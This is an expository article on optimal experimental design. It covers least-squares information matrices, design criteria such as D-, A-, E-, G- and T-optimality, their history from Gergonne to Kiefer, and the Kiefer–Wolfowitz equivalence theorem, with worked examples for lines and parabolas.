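# Optimal experimental design and information gain: how to choose what to measure

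## What a measurement tells you about an unknown quantity

Optimal experimental design is the part of statistics that deals with choosing which measurements to make, and how often to make each, to determine unknown quantities as precisely as the budget allows. An agronomist with twelve fields has to decide how much of a new fertiliser to put on each, and a pharmacologist who can take only a few blood samples from each patient has to decide when to take them. *Optimal experimental design*, a survey by Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), also counts as experiments the placing of sensors, the flight path of an aircraft that carries instruments, and a computationally demanding simulation run to calibrate a simpler one. In all of these, the experimenter has a mathematical model of how the outcome depends on the choice, and can use it to compare plans before carrying them out. This is worthwhile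 only when calculating takes much less time or money than measuring, or when something else limits which experiments are possible. The same calculations also guide algorithms that gather their own data, such as programs that learn by trial and error.

### The linear model and least squares

Much of the theory grew up around one model. The experimenter picks a setting x from those available, and the measurement comes out as

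y = f(x)ᵀθ + ε.

Here θ is a list of p unknown numbers, the parameters, and f(x) is a list of p known numbers, the features, which the experimenter computes from the setting x. The product f(x)ᵀθ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The noise ε has mean zero and variance σ², and the noise in one measurement is unrelated to the noise in any other. For a straight line, the features are (1, x) and the parameters are the intercept and the slope. Adding x² to the features gives a parabola, but the model still counts as linear because it is linear in the parameters.

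Least squares estimates θ by the values that make the sum of squared gaps between measurements and model as small as possible. For n measurements at settings x₁ to xₙ the solution is

θ̂ = M⁻¹ Σ f(xᵢ)yᵢ, where M = Σ f(xᵢ)f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

M is the p-by-p information matrix. Each measurement adds a block f(x)f(x)ᵀ to it, so repeating a measurement ten times adds the same block ten times.

Substituting the model for yᵢ gives the estimate's error, θ̂ − θ = M⁻¹ Σ f(xᵢ)εᵢ, which is a weighted sum of noise terms. The error averages to zero, so the estimate is unbiased, and its covariance matrix is σ²M⁻¹. The diagonal entries are the variances of the estimated parameters. The other entries are covariances, which measure how much the errors in two parameters tend to rise and fall together.

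The matrix σ²M⁻¹ does not depend on the measured values y, so an experimenter who has chosen the features and a list of settings can calculate the precision of the estimates before taking any measurements. Ranking two lists does not require knowing σ², because it multiplies M⁻¹ by the same factor for both.

### Six measurements of a straight line

Suppose the settings run from −1 to 1, the true relationship is a straight line, and you can take six measurements. The information matrix has 6 and Σx² on its diagonal and Σx in the other two positions. Inverting it gives the variance of the estimated slope as σ² divided by the sum of squared distances of the settings from their mean.

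With three measurements at −1 and three at 1, the squared distances from the mean add up to 6, and the slope has variance σ²/6. With six evenly spaced points, at −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, they add up to 2.8, and the variance is σ²/2.8. The instrument, the noise and the cost are the same, so placement alone makes the variance 2.1 times as large. Matching the precision of the two-ended plan takes about 13 measurements if the experimenter repeats the same six positions, and 16 if the points are spread evenly over the whole interval, because finer spacing leaves a smaller share of them near the ends. Statisticians define a plan's efficiency as the number of measurements the best plan would need for the same precision, divided by the number the plan uses. For the slope, the six evenly spaced positions have an efficiency of 47%.

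A lopsided plan shows what the covariances do. Put five measurements at −1 and only one at 1.

| Plan | Variance of intercept (× σ²) | Variance of slope (× σ²) | Covariance (× σ²) | Area of 95% region (× σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three at each end | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 | 3.14 |
| Six evenly spaced | 0.167 | 0.357 | 0 | 4.59 |
| Five at −1, one at 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 4.21 |

The line's height is the intercept at x = 0 and the intercept minus the slope at x = −1. Under the lopsided plan, the estimated height at −1 has variance 0.3 + 0.3 − 2(0.2) = 0.2, in units of σ², as expected from five measurements there. The estimated height at 1 is the intercept plus the slope, and it has variance 1 because it depends on a single measurement. The variances of the intercept and slope alone, both 0.3, are not enough to show this difference in precision.

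The last column of the table measures both parameters at once. If the noise is Gaussian and σ is known, the values of θ that satisfy

(θ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ − θ̂) ≤ cσ²

form an ellipse around the estimate, or an ellipsoid when there are more than two parameters. The constant c depends only on the number of parameters and the chosen confidence level; for two parameters and 95% it is 5.99. Over many repetitions of the experiment, 95% of such ellipses would contain the true θ. The ellipse is long in the directions about which the measurements carry little information, and its area is proportional to 1/√det M, where det M is the determinant of the information matrix. For the two symmetric plans its axes line up with the intercept and the slope. For the lopsided plan it tilts, with its long axis along the poorly known height at x = 1.

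The plan with three measurements at each end is best or tied for best in every column. The other two plans are harder to rank, because even spacing estimates the intercept more precisely, while the lopsided plan estimates the slope more precisely and has the smaller ellipse. To choose between them, the experimenter needs a criterion, a single number computed from M that reflects what they want to know.

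A setting can also be an arrangement of objects. In an example that goes back to Harold Hotelling and Frank Yates, someone has to find the weights of eight objects with eight weighings on a pan balance. Weighing them one at a time gives each estimate a variance of σ². The alternative is to put all eight on the balance every time and vary which objects go in which pan according to a suitable table. The features are then eight numbers, each +1 or −1 according to the object's pan, and M has 8 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Each estimate now has variance σ²/8 for the same number of weighings, because every object is in all of them.

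### Fisher information, and the part a prior plays

Outside the linear model, the counterpart of M is the Fisher information matrix. It is the average of ggᵀ over all the data the model could produce, where g is the gradient of the log probability of the data with respect to θ. The matrix is large when a small change in θ makes the data much less probable. No unbiased estimator can have a covariance smaller than the inverse of this matrix, a limit called the Cramér–Rao bound. In the linear model with Gaussian noise, the Fisher information is M/σ², so least squares reaches the bound exactly, and no other unbiased estimator can make up for badly placed measurements.

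As Huan and colleagues point out, the information in the linear model is the same whatever the true θ, which greatly simplifies design. In other models, the information can depend on θ, the quantity being estimated. For example, one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability θ carries information 1/(θ(1 − θ)) about θ, which is 4 for a fair coin and about 11 for one that lands heads nine times in ten.

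A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for θ that expresses what the experimenter believes before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed data and rescales the result to give the posterior, which expresses what the experimenter believes afterwards. If the prior is Gaussian with covariance S and the noise is also Gaussian, the posterior covariance is (S⁻¹ + M/σ²)⁻¹. The prior therefore acts like a batch of measurements already made, and the posterior covariance again does not depend on the outcomes.

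### Precision is not protection against bias

Everything above assumes the model is correct and tries to make the variance small. The methods Ronald Fisher taught agricultural researchers in the 1920s and 1930s, randomisation and blocking, address a different problem, which is that the model may leave out something that affects the measurements. Suppose the experimenter makes the three measurements at −1 in the morning and the three at 1 in the afternoon, and the instrument drifts upward by δ over lunch. The slope estimate is half the difference between the two group means, so the drift makes it wrong by δ/2. Taking three hundred measurements at each end would not reduce this error, and σ²M⁻¹ does not include it.

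Randomisation deals with this by leaving the order to chance. If the experimenter picks at random among the twenty ways to assign three of the six time slots to the setting −1, the error that drift causes in the estimated slope averages to zero over the possible draws. Cui's textbook *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the general argument for comparing a treatment with a control. Each unit has a fixed outcome under each, and only the assignment is random. Since every unit has the same chance of treatment, the difference between the two group averages is an unbiased estimate of the average effect, without a regression model or any assumption about the noise. Blocking removes a source of variation that the experimenter can identify in advance. In Cui's example, a trial enrols 30 patients with early-stage disease and 30 with late-stage disease, and randomly assigns 15 from each stage to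 treatment and 15 to control, so both groups are guaranteed the same mix of stages.

The two kinds of design are easy to combine. The information matrix determines how many measurements to take at each setting, and a random draw determines which field, patient or hour gets which setting.

### Shares of effort, and the early history

Theorists usually describe a design by the share of measurements at each setting, such as half at each end, rather than by the number, such as three at each end. A continuous design consists of a few settings xⱼ with weights wⱼ that add up to one, and its information matrix is M(w) = Σ wⱼf(xⱼ)f(xⱼ)ᵀ. With n measurements in all, the covariance of the estimates is (σ²/n)M(w)⁻¹, so the choice of weights can be separated from the choice of n. An exact design has a whole number of measurements at each setting. A continuous design may call for three and a half, which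 matters when n is seven but hardly at all when it is seven hundred.

People posed the problem long before this notation existed. The French mathematician Joseph Gergonne published a paper in 1815 on experiments for fitting polynomials, but it went almost unnoticed until Stephen Stigler translated it in *Gergonne's 1815 paper on the design and analysis of polynomial regression experiments* (1974). The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce met the problem in practice while measuring gravity for the US Coast Survey. His "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" appeared in the Survey's report for 1876, which the government printed only in 1879 (University of Navarra, *Publicaciones de Charles S. Peirce sobre determinación de la gravedad*), so it is cited under both dates.

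Peirce's example is a pendulum that can swing from either end. He wanted to estimate a quantity proportional to h₁T₁ − h₂T₂, where T₁ and T₂ are the periods in the two positions and h₁ and h₂ are the distances from the support to the centre of mass. He asked how to divide a fixed amount of time between the positions. If the variance of each measured period is inversely proportional to the time spent on it, t₁ or t₂, the variance of the result is proportional to h₁²/t₁ + h₂²/t₂, which is smallest when t₁/t₂ = h₁/h₂. Peirce reached the same rule for a pendulum free of certain disturbances, but found that the two positions should get equal time under other assumptions about the errors. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, suggests that economics had seen no modern scientific research before Peirce's Note, and points to its graphs and its ratio of marginal utilities.

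Kirstine Smith gave the first systematic treatment of how to place a small, fixed number of observations so that the experimenter learns as much as possible from them. Smith (1918), in *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values*, took this to mean making the largest variance of the fitted curve over the working range as small as possible. For any placement, the variance of the fitted value, averaged over the places of observation, equals σ² times the number of parameters divided by the number of measurements, so the largest variance can't be below that figure. For six measurements of a straight line, the figure is σ²/3. Placing three measurements at each end gives a variance of exactly σ²/3 at the two ends and less everywhere in between, so no other placement has a smaller largest variance.

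Smith found the corresponding designs for polynomials up to the sixth degree. Each design divides the measurements into equal groups, with one more group than the degree of the polynomial. A parabola needs groups at −1, 0 and 1, and a cubic needs them at −1, −0.447, 0.447 and 1. She also treated noise that grows towards the ends of the range, where spreading the groups further apart eventually stops helping. She warned that these placements assume the degree of the polynomial and give the experimenter no way to check it. Lohr (2025), in *Kirstine Smith, Statistical Pioneer*, reports that the paper went largely unnoticed for forty years.

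The modern subject took shape in the twenty years after her death. In 1943 Abraham Wald formally defined the efficiency of a design and used the definition to explain why Latin squares, in which each treatment occurs once in every row and column of plots, had worked so well in agricultural trials. Elfving (1952), in *Optimum Allocation in Linear Regression Theory*, considered a set of possible observations, each of which could be repeated any number of times, and asked which to use and in what proportions. He found that in a model with two parameters, estimating a single combination of them takes only two kinds of observation, and estimating both takes two or three, however many kinds are available. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed scoring an experiment by the information it is expected to yield, measured as a reduction in entropy, but for decades this score was mostly too hard to compute.

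Jack Kiefer labeled the competing criteria with the letters that statisticians still use. *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1959) gave procedures for computing the answer to Elfving's question. In 1960, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved the theorem used to check whether a proposed design is the best one.

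## Decide what should be known precisely, and choose a criterion

The plan with three measurements at each end of the line did well in the table, but it is not the best for every purpose. If the experimenter only wants the height of the line at x = −1, that plan gives a variance of 0.333σ², compared with 0.2σ² for the lopsided plan.

Subtracting one plan's information matrix from another's compares the two plans for all purposes at once. If M₁ − M₂ has no negative eigenvalue, the first plan gives every linear combination of the parameters a variance no larger than the second does. Statisticians call this the Loewner ordering. Three measurements at each end are better than six evenly spaced ones in this sense, because the two matrices differ only in the slope's entry, which is 6 for the first plan and 2.8 for the second. The lopsided plan's matrix has −4 off the diagonal, and subtracting it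 from the matrix for three at each end leaves eigenvalues of 4 and −4, so neither plan dominates the other.

Some other plan might beat them all. *Quantum process tomography via optimal design of experiments* (2019) explains that one can check by finding the best design for estimating one combination of the parameters, repeating this for other combinations, and seeing whether the design changes. For a straight line, the slope is best estimated with half the measurements at each end and the height at −1 with all of them at −1, so no plan is best at everything. According to the review *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, domination in the Loewner sense is the best one can hope for, but it is rare.

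Some field trials do have a Loewner-best design. Suppose the experimenter has already decided to leave half the plots untreated and to use each of two fertilisers on a quarter of them. Pukelsheim (1987), in *Information Increasing Orderings in Experimental Design Theory*, proved that using those same shares inside every block gives the Loewner-best matrix for comparing the treatments. In most other problems the experimenter has to reduce M to a single number, and each way of doing so favours some purposes over others.

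### What each criterion measures

In the formulas below, M is the information matrix of a continuous design, so variances are in units of σ²/n. The letters A, D and E stand for average, determinant and extreme, according to *On optimality of designs with three distinct eigenvalues* (2012).

D-optimality maximises det M, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid for all p parameters at any confidence level. It suits someone who wants to estimate all the parameters and has no reason to favour any of them. Its drawback is that ellipsoids of equal volume can have very different shapes. For example, two uncorrelated estimates with variances 0.01 and 100 have a confidence ellipse of the same area as two with variance 1 each.

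A-optimality minimises tr M⁻¹, the sum of the diagonal entries of M⁻¹, which is p times the average variance of the parameters. It makes most sense when the parameters are quantities of the same kind, such as the weights of eight objects. It ignores covariances, so it doesn't reflect that the lopsided plan estimates one end of the line far more precisely than the other.

E-optimality minimises the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹, or equivalently maximises the smallest eigenvalue of M. The largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹ is the variance of the worst-estimated combination qᵀθ, among all q whose squared coefficients sum to one. The goal is to leave no combination badly known, so two designs with the same largest variance rank equally, even if one estimates everything else far better.

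Often the experimenter cares about particular quantities. c-optimality minimises cᵀM⁻¹c, the variance of a single combination cᵀθ, such as the response at one dose or the difference between two treatments. L-optimality minimises tr(M⁻¹L), where the matrix L specifies the combinations of interest and their importance. It reduces to A-optimality when L is the identity matrix and to c-optimality when L = ccᵀ. A version of D-optimality minimises the volume of the confidence region for a subset of the parameters.

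These narrower criteria ignore everything outside the chosen quantities, sometimes leaving the rest impossible to estimate. In the parabola with features (1, x, x²), the best design for the slope puts half the measurements at −1 and half at 1. Because x² is 1 at both ends, the measurements determine the sum of the intercept and the curvature (the coefficient of x²) but can't separate the two, and M has no inverse. Pukelsheim notes that this can be a legitimate optimum, since the slope remains estimable. It is a poor plan for anyone who may later want the intercept or the curvature.

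The last two criteria concern predictions. G-optimality, the criterion Smith used in 1918, minimises the largest prediction variance over the region of interest, max f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x). I-optimality, sometimes called V-optimality, minimises the average of f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x) over the region and is another special case of L. G suits a calibration curve that has to be reliable everywhere it is read, but it depends entirely on the worst setting, often an extreme that few users need. I reflects typical use, but a design with a low average can still predict badly in part of the region. For continuous designs, D and G have the same optima, by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, which the next section covers.

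All of these criteria also have Bayesian versions, which apply the same formulas to the posterior covariance.

### Why the usual criteria are convex

If an experimenter splits the effort equally between two designs, the information matrix of the combined design is the average of the two matrices. Pukelsheim's minimum requirement is that the combined design score at least as well as the average of the two scores, and he calls a lack of this property fatal. A criterion that is to be minimised meets this requirement if it is a convex function of the weights.

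For c-optimality this follows from the identity

cᵀM⁻¹c = max over u of (2uᵀc − uᵀMu).

For any fixed u, the expression in brackets is linear in M, and so in the weights. The maximum of a set of linear functions is convex, so cᵀM⁻¹c is convex. The A, L and I criteria are sums or averages of terms like this, and E and G are maxima of them. Sums, averages and maxima all preserve convexity, so these criteria are convex too. The determinant needs a separate argument, and statisticians usually minimise −log det M, which is convex.

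Convexity means that if no small change to a design's weights improves it, it is the best design overall. It also means that mixing two equally good designs never gives a worse one. Neither guarantee holds for exact designs, where the weights can't vary smoothly.

A convex criterion can still be awkward to work with. The smallest eigenvalue of M, for example, has no derivative where two eigenvalues tie for smallest. Galil and Kiefer conjectured in 1977 which designs are E-optimal for a quadratic model with several factors, each running from −1 to 1. Dette and Grigoriev proved the conjecture in *E-optimal designs for second-order response surface models* (2014). With two or more factors, the optimal M for this model always has such a tie.

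### A parabola under each criterion

For the model y = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x² + ε, with x between −1 and 1, Pukelsheim's paper reduces the search for an optimal design to choosing one number. The first step averages a design with its mirror image. If the criterion treats left and right alike, convexity guarantees that the result is no worse. The second step moves all the weight to −1, 0 and 1 while keeping the average of x² the same. Because x⁴ is at most x² on this interval, this makes the average of x⁴ as large as possible, and the new information matrix is at least as good in the Loewner ordering. The only remaining choice is the weight w at each end, which leaves 1 − 2w in the middle. Treating left and right alike is reasonable if x is a position, but Pukelsheim points out that it would be absurd if x were time.

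The information matrix then gives

- variance of the intercept: 1/(1 − 2w)
- variance of the slope: 1/(2w)
- variance of the curvature: 1/(2w(1 − 2w))
- det M = 4w²(1 − 2w)
- tr M⁻¹ = 1/(w(1 − 2w)).

Setting the derivative of det M to zero gives w = 1/3, so the D-optimal design splits the measurements equally. The A-optimal design has w = 1/4, which puts half the measurements in the middle and minimizes the trace of M⁻¹ at 8, compared with 9 for the D-optimal design. The E-optimal design has w = 1/5, a result that Dette and Grigoriev credit to Kiefer, and the smallest eigenvalue of M is also 1/5. With 60 measurements, the D-optimal split is 20, 20 and 20, the A-optimal split is 15, 30 and 15, and the E-optimal split is 12, 36 and 12.

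The A design raises the variance of the slope from 1.5 to 2, but lowers the intercept's from 3 to 2 and the curvature's from 4.5 to 4. The average prediction variance over the interval is 4/15 of tr M⁻¹, and the curvature's variance is half of tr M⁻¹. In this model, the same 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 design is therefore best under the A and I criteria and for estimating the curvature alone.

The table gives the efficiency of each design under five criteria. For D, the efficiency is the p-th root of the ratio of determinants, because doubling the number of measurements multiplies the determinant by 2ᵖ.

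| Weights at −1, 0, 1 | D | A | E | G | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (best by D and G) | 100% | 88.9% | 73.1% | 100% | 88.9% |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 (best by A and I) | 94.5% | 100% | 95.5% | 75.0% | 100% |
| 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 (best by E) | 86.5% | 96.0% | 100% | 60.0% | 96.0% |

### A change of units

Suppose the settings from −1 to 1 are in decimetres, and a colleague records them in centimetres, from −10 to 10. The slope per centimetre is a tenth of the slope per decimetre, and the curvature is a hundredth of what it was. Their variances shrink by factors of 100 and 10,000, while the intercept's stays the same. The intercept's variance now makes up almost all of the sum, so the colleague's A-optimal design for the same physical experiment puts 91% of the measurements in the middle and under 5% at each end.

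The D-optimal design stays the same under any invertible change of parameters, such as a switch from the intercept and slope of a line to its heights at two points. If the matrix B converts the old parameters into new ones, the covariance matrix M⁻¹ becomes BM⁻¹Bᵀ, and its determinant is multiplied by (det B)². This factor is the same for every design, so the ranking doesn't change. Pukelsheim also shows that, apart from a constant factor, the determinant criterion is the only one meeting his minimum requirements whose value stays the same under every transformation that preserves volume.

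Like A, the E criterion can favor a different design when the parameters' units change. The c, G and I criteria do not, because they concern a particular quantity or prediction, which is the same whatever units the parameters are in. Anyone using A with parameters in different units should first choose a tolerable error for each parameter and divide its variance by the square of that error. This is L-optimality with a diagonal L.

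### Why not maximise the trace of M?

The A criterion minimises the trace of M⁻¹. Maximising the trace of M avoids the inversion, but Huan and colleagues warn that the two problems are not equivalent. Suppose M has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 under one design, and 5 and 5 under another. The traces of M are 10.1 and 10, which slightly favours the first design, but the traces of M⁻¹ are 10.1 and 0.4, so A strongly favours the second.

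The trace of M is the weighted average of the squared lengths of the feature vectors f(x). Each measurement therefore adds the same amount to the trace however often the experimenter has already taken it, and repeating whichever setting has the longest vector maximizes it. For the parabola, tr M = 1 + 4w, which is largest at w = 1/2. Like the design for the slope alone, this design takes no measurements in the middle, so it can't separate the curvature from the intercept. Pukelsheim uses this example to show that the criterion may have no valid optimum. In some problems every design has the same trace, so the criterion can't rank them. Huan and colleagues, however, cite work that justifies, for nonlinear models, averaging the trace of the Fisher information over a prior. In a linear model the average is just the trace, so averaging wouldn't improve the parabola's design.

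In *General Equivalence Theory for Optimum Designs (Approximate Theory)*, published in 1974, Kiefer brought these criteria into one theory. One family from that work, which Dette and Grigoriev also use, scores a design by

Φₚ(M) = (average of λᵢᵖ)^(1/p),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of M and p is here a number no greater than 1, rather than the count of parameters. At p = 1 this is the average eigenvalue, which ranks designs by the trace of M. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is D. At p = −1 it is A, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the smallest eigenvalue, which is E. The lower p is, the more the worst-known direction counts. For the parabola, the best weight at each end falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 along these four steps.

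### How much the choice matters

John Cornell, who wrote a textbook on mixture experiments, remarked that a design that is best by one criterion is usually close to best by the others, as long as the model stays the same. This is mostly true for the parabola. Using the A design when D is the right criterion wastes 5.5% of the measurements, and the opposite mistake wastes 11%. But the E design has a G-efficiency of only 60%, so it would need two thirds more measurements to match the D design's worst prediction. The A and D designs also differ more for a cubic, where *An extended Generalised Variance, with Applications* (2014) reports a D-efficiency of 91.7% for the A design and an A-efficiency of 85.3% for the D design. Cornell's remark is least reliable for c-optimal designs, which can make other parameters impossible to estimate.

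In some problems, such as the eight weighings of eight objects, all the usual criteria agree. Every entry in the features is +1 or −1, which fixes the trace of M, and among matrices with the same trace, one with equal eigenvalues is best by D, A and E. Leaving an object off the balance would only lower the trace. In 1975 Kiefer introduced the term universal optimality for designs that are best under a whole class of such criteria. *Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2018) gives a larger example, in which the experimenter varies the order of adding a set of components. Running every possible order equally often is D-, A-, E- and G-optimal, and so is any smaller design with the same information matrix. Such results depend on symmetry. The components are interchangeable under the criterion, unlike the intercept, slope and curvature of a parabola.

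### Serving several aims at once

When the criteria disagree, an experimenter can combine them. Pukelsheim and Rosenberger's *Experimental Designs for Model Discrimination* discusses three ways to do this. The experimenter can start from a given design and add the measurements that best serve the remaining aims, optimise a weighted mixture of the criteria, or optimise one criterion while keeping the efficiency under the others above a chosen level.

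For the parabola, suppose the experimenter requires an A-efficiency of at least 95% and then maximises the determinant. The solution is w ≈ 0.306, and the restriction lowers D-efficiency only to 99.4%.

The experimenter may have no good basis for choosing the weights in a mixture or the threshold in a restriction. *CVXSADes* (Yeh and Zhou, 2024) therefore uses the maximin design, which maximizes the lowest efficiency. For D and A on the parabola, this gives w ≈ 0.285, and both efficiencies are 98%. The maximin problem is hard to solve directly, but Yeh and Zhou make it convex by limiting the settings to a grid.

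Working with efficiencies is important here because the raw values of det M and tr M⁻¹ are on different scales, so if they were added, their relative weighting would depend on the units.

### Telling two models apart

Precise parameters are little use if the model is wrong, and a design that is excellent for one model may be unable to expose its faults. T-optimality, which Atkinson and Fedorov introduced in 1975, is a criterion for experiments meant to decide between two models. Take one model η₁(x) as known, and let the rival η₂(x, θ₂) have free parameters. The criterion is

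T(w) = min over θ₂ of Σ wⱼ(η₁(xⱼ) − η₂(xⱼ, θ₂))².

The minimum finds the rival model's closest fit to the known model at the chosen settings, and the T-optimal design makes this closest fit as poor as possible. *Optimal discrimination designs for semi-parametric models* (Dette, Guchenko and colleagues, 2018) explains that when the models differ slightly, the power of a likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the two fit the data, increases with T.

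For a known parabola with curvature θ₂ and a straight line as the rival, a symmetric three-point design with weight w at each end gives T = θ₂² · 2w(1 − 2w). This is largest at w = 1/4, so the T-optimal design is also the A-optimal one. At w = 1/2, the best design for a straight line, T is zero because a straight line can match the parabola at both ends. Measurements taken only at the ends therefore cannot show that the relationship is curved.

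In this example the answer is the same for any curvature, but with nonlinear models it generally depends on the parameter values of the known model. Most of the criticism concerns this dependence, since an experimenter who knew one model completely would have less need of the experiment. Dette and colleagues list extensions that don't assume one model is fully known, or that allow noise that isn't normally distributed. Otsu's 2008 extension requires only the mean of the rival model. The calculations are difficult, and Dette and colleagues showed that the designs Otsu derived were not optimal.

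### From goal to criterion

| What you want | Criterion | Sign of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, with no preference among them | D | A parameter you need to report has a far wider interval than the rest |
| Low average variance for parameters of the same kind | A | The weights shift when you change units |
| No combination of parameters left badly known | E | The worst-known combination is one nobody will use |
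| One particular quantity | c | M has no inverse, or almost none, and you may need other quantities later |
| Several quantities of unequal importance | L | A small change in their importance moves the design a lot |
| Reliable predictions everywhere in a region | G | A few extreme settings that nobody will use determine the design |
| Good predictions on average | I | The variance at a setting you will use is several times the average |
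| A decision between two models | T | The design can't estimate the parameters of the model that wins |

In a linear model these signs are easy to check before the experiment, because all the variances come from M. The experimenter can calculate the variance of each quantity that the final report will contain, and the design's efficiency under two or three other criteria. If one quantity is too imprecise to be useful, the experimenter can increase its weight in L or set a minimum efficiency for it, then recalculate the design.

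## Compute the best allocation of measurements and check that it is best

For the parabola, symmetry reduced the search for a design to one number. Most problems have no such shortcut. An experimenter who can set two factors to a hundred levels each has 10,000 candidate settings, and must decide what share of the measurements to give each one. Under the D criterion, the task is to choose weights w₁ to w_N that

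maximise log det M(w), where M(w) = Σ wᵢf(xᵢ)f(xᵢ)ᵀ, every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1.

Minimising −log det M is a convex optimisation problem with linear constraints, so an allocation that no small change can improve is the best overall. The prediction variance d(x) = f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x), in units of σ²/n, shows which small changes would help.

### Moving a little effort from one design to another

Take two designs with information matrices M and M′, where M has an inverse, and move a share α of the effort from the first to the second. The new matrix is (1 − α)M + αM′. If μ₁ to μ_p are the eigenvalues of M⁻¹M′, then

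log det[(1 − α)M + αM′] = log det M + Σ log(1 − α + αμⱼ).

Every term on the right is a concave function of α, so log det M is concave along any line between two designs. This completes the discussion of convexity, where the determinant required a separate argument. The slope at α = 0 is Σ(μⱼ − 1), which equals tr(M⁻¹M′) − p.

If the second design puts all its effort on a single setting x, then M′ = f(x)f(x)ᵀ and the trace becomes d(x). The slope is therefore

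d(x) − p.

Moving a small share of the measurements to x improves the design if the current prediction variance at x is above p, and worsens it if the variance is below p.

In this notation, Smith's lower limit on the largest variance is p. The weighted average of the variances at a design's own settings is Σ wᵢd(xᵢ) = tr(M⁻¹M) = p, and the largest variance can't be smaller than this average.

### The equivalence theorem

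Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a design is D-optimal exactly when d(x) ≤ p at every available setting. d(x) equals p at the settings that a D-optimal design uses. The proof uses only the slope, the average and concavity.

Suppose first that the design is D-optimal. Then no move has a positive slope, so d(x) − p ≤ 0 everywhere. The variances at the design's own settings average to p and none is larger than p, so they all equal p.

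Suppose instead that d(x) ≤ p everywhere, and take any other design, with weights w′ᵢ. The slope of the log-determinant towards that design is Σ w′ᵢd(xᵢ) − p, which can't be positive because the weights sum to 1. The log-determinant is concave, so if it doesn't rise at the start of the line between the two designs, it doesn't rise later. The other design's determinant is therefore no larger.

A design is D-optimal exactly when it is G-optimal. No design has a largest variance below p, and a D-optimal design has a largest variance of p, so it is G-optimal. Any G-optimal design must therefore also have a largest variance of p, which makes it D-optimal. Smith's 1918 designs are G-optimal, so they are D-optimal as well.

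For the parabola with a third of the measurements at each of −1, 0 and 1, the intercept, slope and curvature have variances of 3, 1.5 and 4.5, as before, and the covariance between intercept and curvature is −3. The prediction variance is

d(x) = 3 + (1.5 − 6)x² + 4.5x⁴ = 3 − 4.5x² + 4.5x⁴ = 3 − 4.5x²(1 − x²).

Between −1 and 1 the subtracted term is never negative, so d(x) is at most 3, the number of parameters. It equals 3 only at −1, 0 and 1. The design is therefore D-optimal among all designs on the interval, including those with dozens of settings.

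Other smooth criteria have theorems of the same form. For A-optimality, the slope of −tr M⁻¹ towards a setting x is f(x)ᵀM⁻²f(x) − tr M⁻¹, so a design with an invertible M is A-optimal when f(x)ᵀM⁻²f(x) is at most tr M⁻¹ at every x. For the 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 design, the left side is 8 − 20x²(1 − x²) and the right side is 8, so the condition holds for all x between −1 and 1 and the design is A-optimal.

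### A guaranteed efficiency for any design

A numerical search stops close to the optimum and not exactly on it. The prediction variance also gives a limit on how far away the optimum can be, without anyone having to know the optimum. Let M* be the best matrix. The quantity (det M*/det M)^(1/p) is the geometric mean of the eigenvalues of M⁻¹M*, and a geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean is tr(M⁻¹M*)/p, or Σ w*ᵢd(xᵢ)/p, which is at most the largest d(x) divided by p. Turning the ratio over gives

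D-efficiency ≥ p / max d(x).

To guarantee 99% efficiency, an experimenter can stop once the largest variance is below p/0.99. For the A criterion, *A Randomized Exchange Algorithm for Computing Optimal Approximate Designs of Experiments* (Harman, Filová and Richtárik, 2018) bases its stopping rule on a different bound, tr M⁻¹ divided by the largest value of f(x)ᵀM⁻²f(x).

The D bound equals the design's G-efficiency, and it can be well below the true D-efficiency. For the 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 design, the bound is 75% and the true D-efficiency is 94.5%.

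### How many settings an optimal design needs

The matrix M is symmetric, so p(p + 1)/2 numbers determine it. Every M is a weighted average of the matrices f(x)f(x)ᵀ, and Carathéodory's theorem states that a point in the convex hull of a set in k dimensions is a weighted average of at most k + 1 members of the set. Any design therefore has the same M as some design with at most p(p + 1)/2 + 1 settings. Pronzato (2008), in *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems*, notes that a D-optimal design needs at most p(p + 1)/2. If M were in the interior of the set of possible matrices, a slightly larger multiple of M would also be possible and have a larger determinant. The best M is therefore on the boundary, which removes one dimension.

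With 10 parameters the limit is 55 settings, whether there are a thousand candidates or a million. The design often uses fewer. For a polynomial model of degree k, d(x) − p is a polynomial of degree 2k that is never positive on the interval. It has a double root at each interior setting in use and can have no more than 2k roots, so the design can use at most k + 1 settings, which are the two ends and k − 1 interior settings. An invertible M needs at least k + 1 settings, so the design has exactly that many.

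The theorem also determines the weights when a design uses only p settings. The prediction variance at setting i is then 1/wᵢ, and the theorem requires this to equal p, so every weight is 1/p. This is why all of Smith's designs divide the measurements into equal groups.

Pronzato shows how much such a plan can differ from common practice. In his example, a drug moves between the blood and other tissue, and the model has four unknown parameters. A conventional plan takes eight blood samples, at 5, 10, 30, 60, 120, 180, 360 and 720 minutes. The D-optimal plan, computed for assumed parameter values, takes two samples at each of 1, 10, 74 and 720 minutes, and estimates the rate at which the body eliminates the drug much more precisely. But it gives no way to test the model, because it has only four distinct times for four parameters.

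### The smallest ellipsoid around the candidates

The problem also has a geometric form. Any ellipsoid that is centred at the origin and contains all the feature vectors f(xᵢ) limits the determinant that a design can reach, and a smaller ellipsoid sets a tighter limit. Let the ellipsoid be zᵀAz ≤ 1 in p dimensions. Averaging this inequality at the points f(xᵢ) over a design's weights gives tr(AM) ≤ 1, and comparing geometric and arithmetic means again gives det M ≤ p⁻ᵖ/det A. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to 1/√det A, so the bound on det M is proportional to the square of the volume.

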